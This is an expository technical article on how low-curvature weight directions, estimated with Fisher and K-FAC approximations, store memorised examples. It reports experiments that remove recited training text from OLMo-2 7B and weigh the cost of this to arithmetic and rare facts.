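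Bernstein and colleagues also deleted directions belonging to one image at a time. With ten classes, an image's Fisher matrix has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. Removing the top nine directions for a random image lowered accuracy on the whole set of random images from 100% to 75.6% on average, but lowered accuracy on test photographs only from 84.3% to 83.4%. The random images therefore shared directions with each other. Doing the same for a mislabelled photograph left accuracy on the other memorised labels at 99.8%, which is much closer to the private-input model.

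### Memorised tasks in a small transformer

A network can memorise something other than a single example. Bernstein and colleagues trained three-block transformers on sequences of pairs (x, y), where y = w·x and x has five entries. They drew w from a fixed list. A model that has learned the general method can estimate w from the earlier pairs and use it to predict the next y. When the list was short, the transformers first got better at values of w that were not on it, then got worse as they memorised the list.

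Keeping only the top directions in the second block's MLP (the two-layer network that follows the attention layer) improved predictions for new values of w, recovering about half the performance lost since the best point in training. It made predictions for the memorised values worse. Doing the same in any other layer made predictions worse for both new and memorised values.

Each memorised w appeared in many training sequences, so the directions that store it are specific to one entry in the list rather than to one example. The averaging argument still applies, but the divisor is closer to the number of tasks than to the number of sequences.

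### Removing recited text from a language model

A language model's exact Fisher matrix is too big to work with, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which uses two much smaller matrices, A and G, for each weight matrix. A holds the average products of pairs of activations entering the weight matrix, and G holds the average products of pairs of gradients at its outputs. K-FAC combines A and G as if the activations and gradients were statistically independent.

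Each pair of an eigenvector v of A and an eigenvector u of G gives one direction in the space of weight matrices, uvᵀ, and its estimated curvature is the product of their eigenvalues. Suppose A has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and G has eigenvalues 4 and 1. The four curvatures are then 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Merullo and colleagues keep directions from highest curvature to lowest until the curvatures of those kept reach a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest. At a share of 60%, only the direction with curvature 12 would remain.

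The first test was on an image transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised. Editing two layers reduced its accuracy on the memorised labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. For the same images, accuracy on the true labels rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and validation accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

For the language model OLMo-2 7B, they estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens and edited three of its 32 layers, keeping 60% of the curvature. The first test used 112-token passages from the training data whose last 48 tokens the unedited model could reproduce from the first 64. The second used famous quotations that the model could finish word for word.

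| Test | Original model | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Trivia questions with an article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
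| Counting objects in a list | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |

The edit impaired recitation far more than anything else. Accuracy changed little on questions that the model could answer from the prompt, but got noticeably worse on questions that required stored facts or calculation. In an example from Merullo and colleagues, the edited model reasons through a problem about sheep exactly as before and writes down 20 + 80 + 160, but gets 220 instead of 260.

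The improvement in Boolean logic, 12 questions out of 250, is less convincing. In the printed example, the edited model reaches the right answer partly by luck. It wrongly splits the expression into two parts joined by "and", and evaluates the first part wrongly. But the second part is false, so the answer is "false" whatever the first part is.

The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, so the loss itself rose by about 0.18. The average loss was therefore not flat along the deleted directions. A threshold of 60% removes every direction in the remaining 40% of the curvature, and some of these are presumably shared by many examples.

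BalancedSubnet, an existing method, trains on a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. At a similar perplexity, it left 6.0% of the training passages intact, but 60% of the quotations, which were not on its list. The curvature edit doesn't train on such a list, though Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

A comparison with singular value decomposition (SVD) is more of a problem for the curvature explanation. SVD uses no data and ranks a matrix's components by how much they contribute to it. Deleting the smallest components of one layer left 3.0% of passages and 17.5% of quotations, at a perplexity of 22.5. On these measures, curvature had no clear advantage in the 7B model. It did better in the 1B model on quotations (27.7% left, against 39.6% with SVD) and in the image transformer on recovering true labels.

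At the input to one layer, memorised passages activated the half of the directions with the lowest curvature 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the tenth with the highest curvature 26% more strongly. Arithmetic and trivia questions resembled the memorised passages in this respect, and the logic questions resembled ordinary text. The edit therefore did the most harm to tasks that relied more on the directions it removed.

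Merullo and colleagues don't know why arithmetic belongs to this group. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that few other inputs use, and either would produce low average curvature. They also don't claim to have erased the passages. Starting the prompt at a different point in a passage doubled the average length of the recited text, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and they expect that further training could bring back more of the text.

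### Why flat directions once looked harmless

Earlier experiments seemed to show that moving the weights in low-curvature directions does not change a network's predictions. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points from a spiral pattern. When they moved the weights by about 10, half the length of the weight vector, in a random direction among the 500 flattest, the classifier labelled every point as before. A step a hundred times shorter among the three steepest directions visibly changed its decision boundary.

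They concluded that the flat directions held no additional information about the function, and that one could compress the network by discarding them. Merullo and colleagues later did something similar to a language model, which kept much of its general ability but lost the passages it had been able to recite.

The private-input model shows how both results can be true. Moving its 1,000 private weights a total distance of 2 in a random direction changes each weight by about 0.06, so no output moves far, and the average loss rises by 0.002. Deleting the single weight of −2 moves the weights the same distance within the same flat subspace and also raises the average loss by 0.002, but the whole change falls on one example, whose output moves from −1 to 1.

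A random step tests whether a typical movement through the flat directions raises the loss. Deleting those directions removes whatever training has stored in them, and the loss on a few examples may depend entirely on that content. A classifier can also learn a spiral pattern with little memorisation of individual points, so the network Maddox and colleagues tested may have had little memorised content to disturb.

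The older view is still a good guide for changing networks. Ikram and colleagues teach a language model new facts while removing the part of each update that lies along high-curvature directions. After 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the model gave the new answer 80.5% of the time when asked questions about the edited facts, compared with 46.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its score on GSM8K rose from 73.5% to 76.0%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 50.0%.

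So arithmetic survived thousands of edits along low-curvature directions, but not the deletion of such directions. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and layers. The results probably differ because an edit adds to the existing weights, while deletion sets their component along a direction to zero.

The editing results also don't establish that the low-curvature directions stored nothing the model had learned. Curvature estimated from as few as 100 text samples was enough to preserve the benchmark scores. A sample that small can't contain most of the rare facts a model has learned, and losing those facts would hardly change the scores on the five benchmarks. When Ikram and colleagues make edits in several rounds, they add curvature measured on the earlier edits to the average, so that later rounds avoid overwriting them.

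### What curvature cannot separate

In the private-input model, the unusual label was an error, but it could equally have been a correct exception to a general rule, such as an irregular plural. The weights, the curvature and the effect of deletion would be the same, except that the model would lose a correct answer. Curvature depends on how many examples use a direction and how strongly they use it, not on whether the stored answer is correct.

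The edit hardly changed the language model's accuracy on common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, but reduced its accuracy on the least common, such as a company's chief executive, by 78% relative to the original. Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by a rough estimate of how common they are, taken from an earlier model with different training data, so the trend is more reliable than the exact order.

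Rare content also contributes to a model's accuracy. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes memorisation as a proposed explanation for how language models fit the tail of their training data, the many things that each occur only a few times. The paper compares rare sequences with duplicated ones in the Pythia models. Other training data tended to make the models forget the duplicated sequences, so those sequences needed more copies.

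Duplication raises the curvature of a weight direction specific to one example. If 100 of the 1,000 examples are copies of the same mislabelled one, they all use the same private weight, and its curvature is 0.1 instead of 0.001. The direction that stores a frequently repeated passage can therefore have the same curvature as the direction for a useful feature of moderate frequency. Deleting low-curvature directions would then remove a rare fact before the repeated passage.

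Useful features can be common and still get lost if they are weak. In the barcode model, an informative input stands out from the barcode only if its variance exceeds

1 + √(d/(n − r)),

which is 1.50 for 50 barcode inputs, 200 examples and one informative input. Below that, the eigenvectors of the sample mix the informative input with the barcode, and no cutoff can keep one without the other. Bernstein and colleagues found that with few wrong labels it was then best to delete nothing. With more wrong labels, the lowest error came from deleting some directions and accepting the loss of some useful information.

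The choice of examples used to measure curvature gives some control over how the directions are ranked. To keep a rare skill, someone can include many examples of it when calculating the average, which raises the curvature of the directions it uses. In the private-input model, including the exception 100 times among 1,000 examples would raise its curvature a hundredfold. But this only protects skills that someone thought to include, and it would protect an error in the same way.
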